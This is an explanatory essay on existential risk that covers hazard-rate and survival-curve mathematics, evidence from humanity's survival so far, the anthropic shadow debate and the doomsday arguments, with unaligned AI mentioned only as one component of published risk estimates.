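# Where humanity stands on the existential risk curve, and how much time it may have

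## What is the risk curve, and what does it mean to ask where we are on it?

Existential risk is the probability that, within a stated period, humanity dies out or suffers some other loss just as permanent. Philosophers, economists and forecasters have studied it since about 2000, and many of them believe it is higher now than it was for nearly all of human history. They focus mostly on nuclear war, pandemics (especially engineered ones), climate change and advanced artificial intelligence.

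The risk curve is a graph of this danger over time. Its height at each date is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens then, if it has not happened already. Asking where humanity stands on the curve means asking how high the risk is today, whether it is rising, and what it will be in the future.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Most later definitions of existential risk derive from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines a risk as existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom distinguished these risks from disasters he called endurable, such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, which would be horrible but from which humanity could eventually recover.

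Extinction alone is too simple a definition of existential catastrophe, for reasons Greaves (2023) gives in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity must end at some point, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can count. Extinction would also not obviously be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* gave way to successors who kept what matters about us, which for Greaves is intelligence and sentience. Several outcomes short of extinction look about as bad. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a few survivors living at subsistence level, with technological civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the whole world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

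An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity could recover, such as the death of a tenth of the population. Confusing the two can throw an estimate off by a factor of ten or more. According to *Charting the precipice*, a 2023 report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, participants in a forecasting contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought AI was ten to a hundred times less likely to cause extinction than to cause a global catastrophe.

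Greaves points out that, under this definition, someone living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not know whether an existential catastrophe had happened, because they could not know whether the takeover was permanent. Strictly speaking, even the claim that no existential catastrophe has happened yet is a judgement, though hardly anyone disputes it.

### From yearly risk to the odds of survival

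Actuaries describe human mortality with a hazard rate, the chance that a person alive at the start of a year dies during it. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Anders Sandberg (2017), then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered a colleague's suggestion that one could draw up a mortality table for humanity. He concluded that nobody knows enough to fill in a sensible table, but the mathematics also applies to a species.

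Suppose the hazard rate is 1% in the first year and 2% in the second. Humanity gets through both years with probability 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%. Over a longer stretch there are more factors to multiply, and as long as each yearly risk is small, the product comes very close to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the sum of the risks. If time runs continuously instead of in yearly steps, the sum becomes the area under the curve. Writing h(t) for the hazard rate at time t, and S(t) for the probability that humanity reaches time t without an existential catastrophe, this gives

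S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

The integral, the area under the curve from now until t, is the cumulative risk. It can exceed 1, so it is not itself a probability. An area of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, an area of 1 means 63%, and an area of 3 means 95%. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner build their model of growth and survival on this formula and call the graph the hazard curve.

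Over very long periods, even a low constant risk adds up. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting another 10,000 years, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting another 100,000. If the cumulative risk were instead 0.1 in the first century and halved in each century after that, the first century would be about ten times more dangerous, but the total area under the curve would be 0.2, and humanity would have an 82% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the general condition that, leaving natural disasters aside, indefinite survival is possible only if the total area is finite. This means roughly that the world must keep getting safer, and fast enough. If the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, it approaches zero, but the area under it still grows without limit, so catastrophe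 is eventually certain.

### Why "one in six this century" is not today's risk

Published estimates usually give one number for a long period. The best known is from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six in *The Precipice* (2020). That number doesn't tell us how much danger we are in now, because the risk may not be spread evenly over the hundred years.

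A one-in-six chance corresponds to a cumulative risk, or area under the curve, of about 0.18. Over a century, a constant hazard of 0.18% a year gives that total, and so does a hazard of 0.02% a year for ninety years followed by about 1.6% a year for ten. The century risk is the same on both paths, but on the second the present hazard is one-ninth as high, and the hazard in the final decade is about eighty times the present level.

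Ord's picture looks more like the second path. Rethink Priorities reports that about 10 percentage points of his total come from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), and about 3 each from engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, Ord described AI and engineered pandemics as risks that the next hundred years would bring, whereas nuclear weapons and climate change were already here. Trammell argues that because most of Ord's figure comes from developments Ord expected later in the century, the hazard at the time of writing could be far lower. Purely for illustration, he supposed a current rate of 1% a century, or about 0.01% a year. Ord was writing in 2020, and some of the developments he expected may be much closer now.

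A risk estimate for a long window can hide how the risk is changing, as well as how high it is now. Suppose that on the second path the hazard drops back to 0.02% a year after the bad decade. The risk over the next hundred years is one in six today, and it will still be one in six fifty or ninety years from now, because each of those windows contains the whole bad decade. But over the same ninety years, the risk for the next *ten* years rises from 0.2% to 15%.

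### State risk and transition risk

The usual explanation for why the danger would be concentrated in a single decade relies on a distinction between state risks and transition risks, which Bostrom made prominent in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous condition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's online EA Forum, gives asteroids as an example. Without any means of deflecting them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. The risk from large nuclear arsenals builds up in the same way. A transition risk (the forum's "step risk") comes from going through a change once, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes. In slides for a talk on their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the examples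 of work at a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI with unknown but immediate effects.

A state risk raises the risk curve for as long as the state lasts. A transition risk is a spike, and its area determines how much it lowers the chance of survival. Sandberg treats it as an instantaneous event that multiplies the probability of survival by some fraction. The probability of surviving to a given later date is then the same whenever the event happens before that date, provided that neither the fraction nor the hazard afterwards depends on the timing. Both are large assumptions, because a world that had more time to prepare might face a smaller spike, and getting through the transition might reduce other risks.

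The forum entry associates state risks with nature and transition risks with human activity. That seems too neat, since nuclear arsenals are human-made but pose a state risk. A single technology can also carry both kinds of risk. Superhuman AI, for example, would pose a transition risk when first built and a state risk over the centuries that people lived beside many such systems. Still, the distinction explains how a low estimate of the present hazard and a high estimate for the century can both be right. Trammell guessed that most of the current hazard comes from things that already exist, such as weapons stockpiles and an unstable climate, and little of it from ongoing research. Most of Ord's total for the century, by contrast, comes from transitions that he thought humanity had yet to make.

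### Level, direction and time left

People who ask "where are we on the curve?" may want to know how high the hazard is now, whether it is rising or falling, or how much time is left. These questions need different evidence, and answering one does not answer the other two.

The level is hard to establish because existential catastrophe has no track record. Ord told Fitch that measuring a one-in-a-hundred chance by experiment might take a thousand trials, and for existential catastrophe there can be none to learn from. We have to rely on what he calls evidential probability, a judgement of how likely the event is given the best evidence available. Two careful people can therefore estimate today's hazard differently without either making a mistake in arithmetic.

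The public seems to care most about whether the risk is rising or falling. In *The Precipice Revisited*, written almost four years after the book appeared, Ord says that the question people ask him most is how the risks have changed. A change in the estimate doesn't always mean that the risk itself has changed. If biologists discovered tomorrow that a lethal virus is easier to make than anyone had supposed, every sensible estimate would go up, even though the virus had been just as easy to make the day before. To show that the hazard itself is rising, one has to point to a change in the world, such as more warheads, cheaper DNA synthesis, a lapsed treaty, or a more capable machine.

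"Time left" is the least precise of these phrases. It can mean the time until the hazard peaks, the median time to a catastrophe (the time until the probability of survival falls to one half), or the time left to act. The table gives the median for four paths, each with a one-in-six risk over the first hundred years.

| Path of the hazard rate | Hazard now, per year | Median time to catastrophe |
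|---|---|---|
| 0.18% a year for ever | 0.18% | about 380 years |
| 0.02% for 90 years, then about 1.6% for ever | 0.02% | about 130 years |
| 0.02% for 90 years, about 1.6% for 10, then 0.02% for ever | 0.02% | about 2,650 years |
| 0.02% for 90 years, about 1.6% for 10, then zero | 0.02% | none: 5 chances in 6 that it never comes |

The last three paths are indistinguishable for the first century, but their median times to catastrophe range from 130 years to never, depending on what follows the bad decade. The average time to a catastrophe is an even less useful summary, because any chance of surviving forever makes it infinite. The median is also different from the date when the danger peaks. On the third path, the danger peaks after ninety years, but humanity has an 85% chance of surviving that decade.

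The time left to act is shorter than the time to the peak, often much shorter. If the bad decade begins in ninety years and the necessary safeguards take twenty years to build, the work must start within seventy. If nobody knows when that decade begins, a prudent planner also has to allow for early dates. The last useful moment to start may be close even if the median is thousands of years away.

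### The shapes the curve might have

Because the far end of the curve matters so much, writers argue about its shape at least as much as its present height. The simplest shape is a flat line, which Sandberg uses for the ongoing background risk from dangers such as asteroids and supernovas. On a flat curve, the present is as dangerous as any other time, and humanity's expected remaining lifetime is the same however long it has already lasted. The probability of surviving forever is zero.

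A risk curve that keeps rising resembles human mortality, where the yearly chance of death increases with age. Sandberg sees some reason to expect such a rise in the present era, because each dangerous invention adds a new state risk to the existing ones. If the risk never stops rising, catastrophe is certain, and it will probably come sooner than we would expect from today's hazard alone.

The curve could also have a single hump, with risk unusually high now but falling to a lasting low level if humanity survives. This is called the time of perils hypothesis. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic version, the existential risk Kuznets curve, in which technology first raises the danger and growing wealth later pays for safety. Whether the risk will fall is much disputed. The level at which it settles matters as much as the hump. If it settled at 1% a century, the median time to catastrophe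 would be about 7,000 years, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of years that Ord says the Earth will remain habitable.

There might also be more than one hump. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* introduces a "Great Filters Hypothesis", on which humanity will face a number of periods of unusually high risk. A single time of perils is the special case in which there is only one. *Charting the precipice* includes a future with more than one such period among its alternatives to the single hump. In that future, AI helps humanity survive the first period, but humanity does not survive a later one. If there were five humps, each with a one-in-six risk, humanity would have a 40% chance of surviving them all, even if there were no risk in between.

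The assumed shape of the risk curve can greatly affect the result. Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability of an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation within a thousand years using several structures for the hazard, including a time-of-perils model and a causal model in which the hazard depends on the growth of capabilities and of governance. The median estimates ranged from about 1% to about 49%, and he attributes nearly all of that spread to the choice of structure. The work is a single-author preprint and the percentages deserve little weight, but a large effect from structure is expected given how much the table's medians change when the curves differ only after the first century.

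### How the present came to look unusually dangerous

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and, almost at once, gaining the power to alter their worlds. Some limit what they may do and pass safely through the time of perils, while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish. Sagan was already describing the single-hump curve, in which risk rises and then falls for the civilisations that survive.

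The philosopher Derek Parfit had reached a similar view a decade earlier. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history". He cited the speed of scientific change and the prospect of even greater powers to transform ourselves and our surroundings. He thought that if humanity acted wisely, it would survive its most dangerous period, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy if they had to. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes these passages and argues that the hinge claim is false. But he takes the claim to be about how much influence people alive today have over the future, so one can reject it and still think the hazard rate is high.

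Ord told Fitch that for most of two hundred thousand years humanity faced only natural risks, and that with the atomic bomb the risks it posed to itself rose above that background. He compares the period since then to a walk along a narrow ledge. Humanity's power has grown exponentially and its wisdom has not kept up. He thinks this cannot last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either learn to protect itself or fall. *The Precipice* opens with a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962 the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, out of radio contact and under depth charges, ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the group's other three submarines, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough to fire, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

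The episode is good evidence that a nuclear war could have started that day. It is weaker evidence about existential risk, since a war might have killed hundreds of millions of people and still left survivors able to rebuild. Sagan, Parfit and Ord believed that the danger is high and that it will pass, and the episode is evidence only for the first claim. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who think this hypothesis is probably right, concede to its critic David Thorstad that its supporters have mostly asserted it with little defence.

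## What does humanity's survival so far tell us about the risk today?

Humanity's only track record with existential risk is one of survival. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which is strong evidence that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other long-standing natural dangers rarely wipe out a species like ours. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years, which is much weaker evidence about the dangers humans have created. Some philosophers doubt that past survival is a good guide to safety, since nobody would be here to observe human extinction. Others try to estimate how much time is left using only our position in human history.

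### Two hundred thousand years of natural dangers

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates natural risk from how long humanity has survived, which reflects every natural danger, known or unknown. Adding up the chance that each known hazard kills everyone would omit any hazard that nobody has thought of.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a flat risk curve, in which the yearly chance of extinction, μ, is constant. This assumption fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The probability of lasting t years is then e^(−μt). If μ were one in 14,000, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. If μ were one in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. They therefore consider a natural extinction rate above one in 14,000 almost impossible, and a rate above one in 87,000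 unlikely. If the rate varied over time, the same limits would apply to its average.

The limits get tighter if the record starts earlier.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk unlikely to exceed | Yearly risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
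| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A risk of one in 87,000 a year is about 0.11% a century, and one in 870,000 is about 0.01%. Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at one in six, which is about 145 times the first figure and 1,450 times the second. If his estimate is even roughly right, nearly all of the danger comes from human activity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the lowest of these limits when they leave natural disasters out of their model.

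That lowest limit deserves less confidence than the others. Several human species died out during the two million years, and the genus survived because at least one species was always left. Now there is only one, so the relevant risk is to a single species. The limit based on 200,000 years doesn't have this problem.

These limits can be checked against the extinction rates of other mammals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil estimates as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a one-in-560,000 chance per year for each species. Another estimate is 0.4, or one in 2.5 million. Both rates are well below the limits from 200,000 years, as expected if those limits are sound, though the higher one is slightly above the one-in-870,000 limit for the genus. Among our closest relatives, *Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* for about 700,000,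 so special luck isn't needed to explain our own 200,000 years.

The frequency of natural catastrophes is also consistent with a natural extinction risk below one in 87,000 per year. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Supervolcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres are more frequent, with one estimate putting them at one every 17,000 years. The risk would be about five times the limit if every one were fatal, but at that rate humanity has already survived about a dozen. One was Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, the most severe eruption of the past two million years. Archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it.

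These limits apply only to dangers that have not grown. Modern travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The natural baseline is still useful. Anyone who puts the current annual chance of extinction from natural disease above one in 1,000 must also think that modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14 times under the most cautious limit, or at least 870 times under the tightest.

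The long record is also less informative about existential catastrophes that fall short of extinction. For almost all of those 200,000 years there was no civilisation, so we can't use them to estimate how often natural disasters would destroy one beyond repair.

### What the years since 1945 can rule out

The same calculation works for the nuclear age, with 81 years in place of 200,000. If the hazard rate had been a constant h per year, humanity's probability of surviving from 1945 to 2026 would have been (1 − h)^81. This falls to 5% when h is about 3.6%, so at the 95% confidence level we can rule out only annual hazard rates higher than that.

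This is a very weak limit, since a species facing a hazard of 3.6% a year would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a century. Under the one-in-a-million standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply to natural risk, 81 years of survival would rule out only hazards above about 16% a year.

The record is little help in choosing between estimates below the limit. If the hazard had been 0.01% a year, humanity would have had a 99% chance of surviving the 81 years. At 0.18% a year, the constant rate equivalent to Ord's one in six per century, the chance would have been 86%. Survival was likely in both cases, so it favours the lower hazard by only about 1.15 to 1. Even at 0.85% a year, equivalent to a 57% chance of catastrophe per century, humanity would have had a 50% chance of surviving this long.

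Also, the limit is on the average hazard since 1945, so today's hazard may be higher if some of the dangers are new. Surviving ten years with a new technology rules out only hazards from it above 26% a year. There is no record of survival alongside machines more capable than any yet built.

Turning a weak upper limit into an estimate requires a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible level of risk before looking at the record. Laplace's rule of succession is one way to supply a prior. If an event has happened S times in T trials, the rule gives a probability of (S + 1)/(T + 2) that it happens in the next trial. With 81 yearly trials and no catastrophe, that is 1 in 83, or 1.2%, for the coming year. Updated after each safe year, the rule gives a 55% chance of catastrophe in the next century.

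This use of the rule is flawed because the forecast depends on how the years are divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists who reach different forecasts from the same quiet decade, because one counts it as a single trial and the other as ten. Similarly, if the 81 years are one trial, the rule gives a one in three chance of catastrophe in the next 81 years, but if they are 81 trials, it gives almost one in two. The discrepancy comes from the rule's prior, which treats every probability of catastrophe from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a single trial. Someone who counts in years therefore starts out believing that humanity has only one chance in 101 of surviving its first century.

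Sevilla and Erdil propose a replacement that doesn't depend on the unit of time. If an event hasn't happened in T years, the probability that it won't happen in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). With T = 81 and t = 100, this gives a 45% chance of survival, so the risk for the century is again 55%.

That 55% is not a serious estimate. The new formula amounts to adding one imaginary event to the record, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that it is a poor guide when the observation period is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait before the first event. At the end of the first year of the nuclear age, it would have given a 50% chance of catastrophe in the second. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that the original rule tends to overestimate the probability of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50% chance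 in the first time step. The choice of starting date matters even more than the choice of unit. If T is 200,000 years instead of 81, the formula gives a risk of 0.05% for the next century, about a thousand times lower.

The table below shows how 81 years of survival changes four priors, assuming a constant hazard. The last three are exponential priors, which assign steadily lower probability to higher hazards.

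| Prior for the yearly hazard | Average hazard before the evidence | Average hazard after 81 safe years | Risk over the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely (Laplace) | 50% | 1.2% | 55% |
| Exponential, average 1% | 1% | 0.55% | 36% |
| Exponential, average 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.093% | 8.5% |
| Exponential, average 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0099% | 1.0% |

Humanity's survival since 1945 drastically lowers the highest prior estimate of the risk and leaves the lowest almost unchanged. Two people whose prior estimates averaged 0.1% and 0.01% a year would still disagree by nearly a factor of ten. Survival is therefore good evidence against extreme pessimism, but settling the narrower disagreement requires other evidence, such as how often the world has come close to nuclear war.

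### The anthropic shadow

The calculations so far have treated survival like any other observation. But if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to make them. They may therefore suffer from an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can observe the evidence.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the past looks safer than it was because only survivors can study it. In their example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years of human evolution, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 200 planets with these odds, 100 would have the eruption, and observers would survive on ten of those. Observers would also survive on the 100 planets without an eruption. Only ten of the 110 planets with observers would therefore have an eruption in their past. That is a rate of one in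 11, while the true chance was one in two, or 5.5 times higher.

The discrepancy is larger for deadlier events. If a type of event always kills everyone, no observers will find one in their past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record for events certain to wipe out humanity. They call the part of history that observers could not have found in their own past the "anthropic shadow". It includes, for example, a recent impact by an asteroid 100 kilometres across, so in their view the lack of such a crater from the last million years doesn't prove that these impacts are very rare.

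If that is right, the upper limits on natural extinction risk might be far too low. Perhaps a species needs about 200,000 years to develop science. Any species able to date its own fossils would then find that it had survived a long time, however high the extinction rate.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues try to measure the bias. They assume that early humans must pass some further step, such as developing language, writing or science, before they can study their own record. In their simplest model, this step happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if the step is extremely slow, the one-in-87,000 limit rises only to about one in 53,000, and the one-in-14,000 limit to about one in 12,000. The correction is small because, if extinction were very likely in each period, the few species that became observers would mostly have done so unusually fast, and so would have short histories. If extinction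 typically came after 1,000 years and observers typically took a million years to appear, the observers that did appear would still have only about 1,000 years behind them.

The bias becomes severe only if early observers are almost impossible, as in a model where science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible. If the extinction rate were one in 10,000 a year, the odds against humanity surviving that long would be hundreds of millions to one. If a model allows for such extreme luck, there is no good reason to rule out the less extreme luck of science arriving early. They also point out that some African communities made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the pace of cultural development evidently varied a great deal.

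### Why survival still counts as evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas goes further and argues that no correction is needed. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), he accepts that survivors will tend to see fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest. But he argues that their survival is itself evidence of a lower chance of eruptions.

A calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose life on a planet has survived ten periods with one eruption, and each eruption had a 90% chance of ending it. We can compare two hypotheses, that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 and that it is 1 in 11.

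- Given that life survived, one eruption in ten periods is about four times as likely on the one-in-two hypothesis. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
- Life had only a 0.25% chance of surviving all ten periods on the one-in-two hypothesis, and a 43% chance on the one-in-11 hypothesis. Survival therefore favours the lower chance by about 168 to 1.

The combined evidence favours the lower chance by about 40 to 1. Thomas shows that in a long record the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good estimate of the true chance. He considers the shadow argument a case of base-rate neglect, the error a doctor makes when reading a test result without considering how common the disease is.

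Thomas also asks us to imagine a Martian called Jill who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. She would have existed whether or not life on Earth had ended, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow. She can use the fact that humans have lasted 200,000 years to estimate how often species like ours go extinct. A human called Jack knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should bear on the extinction rate. Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, but he should base his beliefs on the evidence he has rather than on evidence he might have had.

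This applies to the models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who take it as given that humans became observers and ask what the 200,000 years add. Thomas replies that humans had to survive a long time to become observers, and that this survival should count too. Once it does, the likelihood of each extinction rate is the original e^(−μt) multiplied by a factor that is the same for every rate, so the comparison between rates doesn't change. The original limits still hold, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop.

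Thomas's argument seems convincing on the central point, but it assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way even when the number of people who will ever live depends on the outcome. The doomsday arguments challenge this assumption. A reader who rejects it can still rely on the earlier result that the correction is usually small.

The anthropic shadow matters less than one might expect for the years since 1945, because only extinction, or something close to it, removes the observers. An irreversible collapse or a permanent world dictatorship would leave people alive to know it had happened, so the absence of such events from the record is ordinary evidence of how likely they are. The main problem with the post-war record is that it covers only 81 years.

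### Evidence from outside the shadow

We don't need to settle the dispute for some hazards, because we can estimate their frequency from evidence that didn't depend on our survival. Ćirković and colleagues review the main natural ones. Astronomers can estimate how often stars explode by looking at other galaxies, and how often a star or black hole might pass close to the Sun from what they know of our part of the Milky Way. They can search for asteroids directly. Past impacts can also be studied from the Moon's craters, which have hardly eroded, though scientists can't yet date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones date from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago.

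The risk from supervolcanoes is harder to estimate because all the evidence of past eruptions is on Earth. But other species faced the same eruptions, and humans could exist to study them whether or not those species survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that most great apes show no sign of a population crash around the time of the Toba eruption, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. This makes it less likely that humanity survived only by extraordinary luck. The extinction rates of other mammals are useful for the same reason.

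The extreme case is vacuum decay, a speculative event in which empty space would change to a lower energy state and destroy everything nearby. Ćirković and colleagues say that Earth's survival is no evidence of how often this happens, since nobody could survive it. In 2005, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark instead used Earth's date of formation to estimate the frequency. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction arrived, but Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated with 95% confidence that the typical time between such events is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas thinks this indirect method is unnecessary. Taking the survival of our region of space at face value gives at least 4.5 billion years, which makes little practical difference.

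These methods help little with human-made dangers. We can't observe the effects of nuclear arsenals or engineered viruses on other planets, and deep history contains no examples of either. The methods are more useful for events that stop short of extinction, such as laboratory accidents and false alarms, because these leave records.

### Gott's interval

The doomsday arguments are attempts to infer how long humanity has left without examining any hazard. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the simpler one in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He assumed only that he was a random intelligent observer, with no special place in the history of his species.

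Suppose that you observe something at a random moment in its existence. There is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of its lifetime, so that between 2.5% and 97.5% of it has passed. If 2.5% has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past. If 97.5% has passed, it is one thirty-ninth as long. The future therefore lies between these limits with 95% probability. Gott put the past of *Homo sapiens* at 200,000 years, which gives

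200,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 5,100 years, and 200,000 × 39 = 7.8 million years.

Gott told PBS that these figures are in line with the lifetimes of other species, such as 1.6 million years for *Homo erectus* and 300,000 for the Neanderthals. He also tested the rule on the 313 world leaders who were in power on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. He reports in *Space Longevity* that the rule had been right for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided and assuming that nobody would hold office past the age of 100.

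Gott's rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + t/T) that something which has lasted T years will last another t. This is exactly Sevilla and Erdil's formula for an event that has never happened, so the rule is less independent of other methods than it looks. For a species 200,000 years old, it implies a hazard of about one in 200,000 a year now, declining as the species ages. That is a reasonable figure for natural risk. But if we apply the rule to the 81 years since 1945, the 95% interval for the remaining nuclear age runs from about two years to about 3,200. This is not a forecast of extinction, because the nuclear age could end with disarmament, but it shows how much the result depends on which past period one chooses to measure.

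The physicist Carlton Caves objected in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that we usually know more about a thing than its age. He points out that the chance of surviving to some later date depends only on the death rate between now and then, and that most things have characteristic time scales, which belong in the prior. Gott was 46.3 years old when his paper came out, so his rule gave him a one in three chance of living past 139, which is far too high given what we know about human lifespans. The rule's success with world leaders doesn't answer this objection, because a rule can be right about a large, mixed group and still give absurd odds for a member we know more about.

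As with Gott at 46, we know something about what could kill humanity. Its risk of extinction over the next century depends on weapons, viruses and machines that did not exist for most of its 200,000 years. Gott's interval is a sensible default for someone who knows only the age of our species, but everyone making these estimates knows more than that.

### The argument from birth rank

The second doomsday argument originated with the astrophysicist Brandon Carter, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it at length. It uses a count of people instead of years to revise an existing estimate of humanity's prospects.

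Thomas gives a simplified version of the argument. Suppose you know the world contains either 10 people or 100, but you don't yet know which of them you are. Your chance of being Jacob is one in 10 in the small world and one in 100 in the large world. Learning that you are Jacob therefore favours the small world by ten to one.

Carter and Leslie apply the same reasoning to everyone who will ever live. Let N be the total number of humans, past and future, and let r be your birth rank, your place in the order of births. If you are equally likely to be any of the N people, the probability of having any particular rank is 1/N. Bayes's theorem then gives

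P(N | r) ∝ P(N) × 1/N, for every N that is at least r.

About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that humanity will end after 200 billion births and a 99% chance that it will end after 200 trillion. Your birth rank is a thousand times as likely if the total is 200 billion, so the odds change from 1:99 to 1,000:99, and the probability of the shorter future rises from 1% to 91%. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach 200 billion births in less than 800 years.

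How alarming the argument is depends on which futures one compares. At a constant birth rate, about 113 billion people will ever have been born if catastrophe comes in a hundred years, and about 230 billion if it comes in a thousand. The argument favours the earlier date by a factor of only two. If humanity lasted 500 million years, the total would be more than half a million times larger than if it ended in a century. Someone who started with a one in six chance of catastrophe this century, and a five in six chance of a 500-million-year future, would have to raise the chance of catastrophe to more than 99.99%. The argument is therefore most troubling for people who hope that humanity will survive a brief period of danger and then last almost indefinitely.

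### What survives the replies

Many critics reply that there is no fact about which observers to count, which is known as the reference class problem. Our birth rank is higher if the class includes *Homo erectus*, and much lower if it includes only people who understand probability. Changing the class from *Homo sapiens* to the genus *Homo* multiplies Gott's interval by ten, to between about 51,000 and 78 million years. Counting births instead of years changes the interval even more. The lower limit is then 1/39 of the number of births so far, which humanity would reach in only about 20 years at the present birth rate. The end of a reference class also need not be an existential catastrophe, if *Homo sapiens* gives way to the kind of successors that Greaves describes.

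The choice of reference class does not fully answer the Carter–Leslie argument, because almost any class that includes us and our distant successors produces some shift towards a shorter future. The self-indication assumption is a more complete answer. It holds that your existence is evidence for there being many observers, so a world with a thousand times as many people was a thousand times as likely to contain you. This exactly cancels the shift towards the small world, and the probability in the example returns to 1%.

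But the same assumption would also make us almost certain of whichever cosmological theory implies the most observers, before we had any astronomical evidence. Bostrom popularized this objection with his story of a presumptuous philosopher who tells physicists that they don't need to run their experiment.

Thomas avoids the self-indication assumption by relying on a principle about chance. If you know that a coin is fair, you should normally give heads a probability of one half, even if heads would lead to a much larger population. It would be strange to need a theory of how the outcome affects the number of people in the world before you could reason about a coin. Thomas admits that this principle conflicts with what seems natural to believe when you have no idea who you are. He would keep it anyway, because such total ignorance is bizarre compared with an ordinary coin toss. In the preprint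 *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) also argues against giving observers a special place, since the same kind of selection problem can arise for any set of things.

On Thomas's view, our birth rank supports the opposite conclusion to Carter and Leslie's: 100 billion people have already been born, so humanity has lasted a long time, which is evidence that the hazard has been low. Philosophers still disagree about these principles, so we can't call the doomsday argument refuted. Anyone who expects humanity to have an enormous future still has to explain why it isn't surprising to find themselves so near its beginning.

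However, neither doomsday argument is much use for estimating today's risk, whichever reply is right. A person in 1926 who knew the age of our species and the approximate number of births would have reached nearly the same conclusions as a person in 2026. The arguments don't account for anything that happened in between, including the invention of nuclear weapons.

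## How can the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened be calculated?

An estimate that covers nuclear weapons or engineered viruses has to start from the ways they could cause an existential catastrophe. None of these has ever happened in full, but parts of them have. Crises have brought countries close to nuclear war, viruses have escaped from laboratories, and wars have killed a few per cent of the world's population. Researchers try to estimate the chance of a full catastrophe from these partial events.

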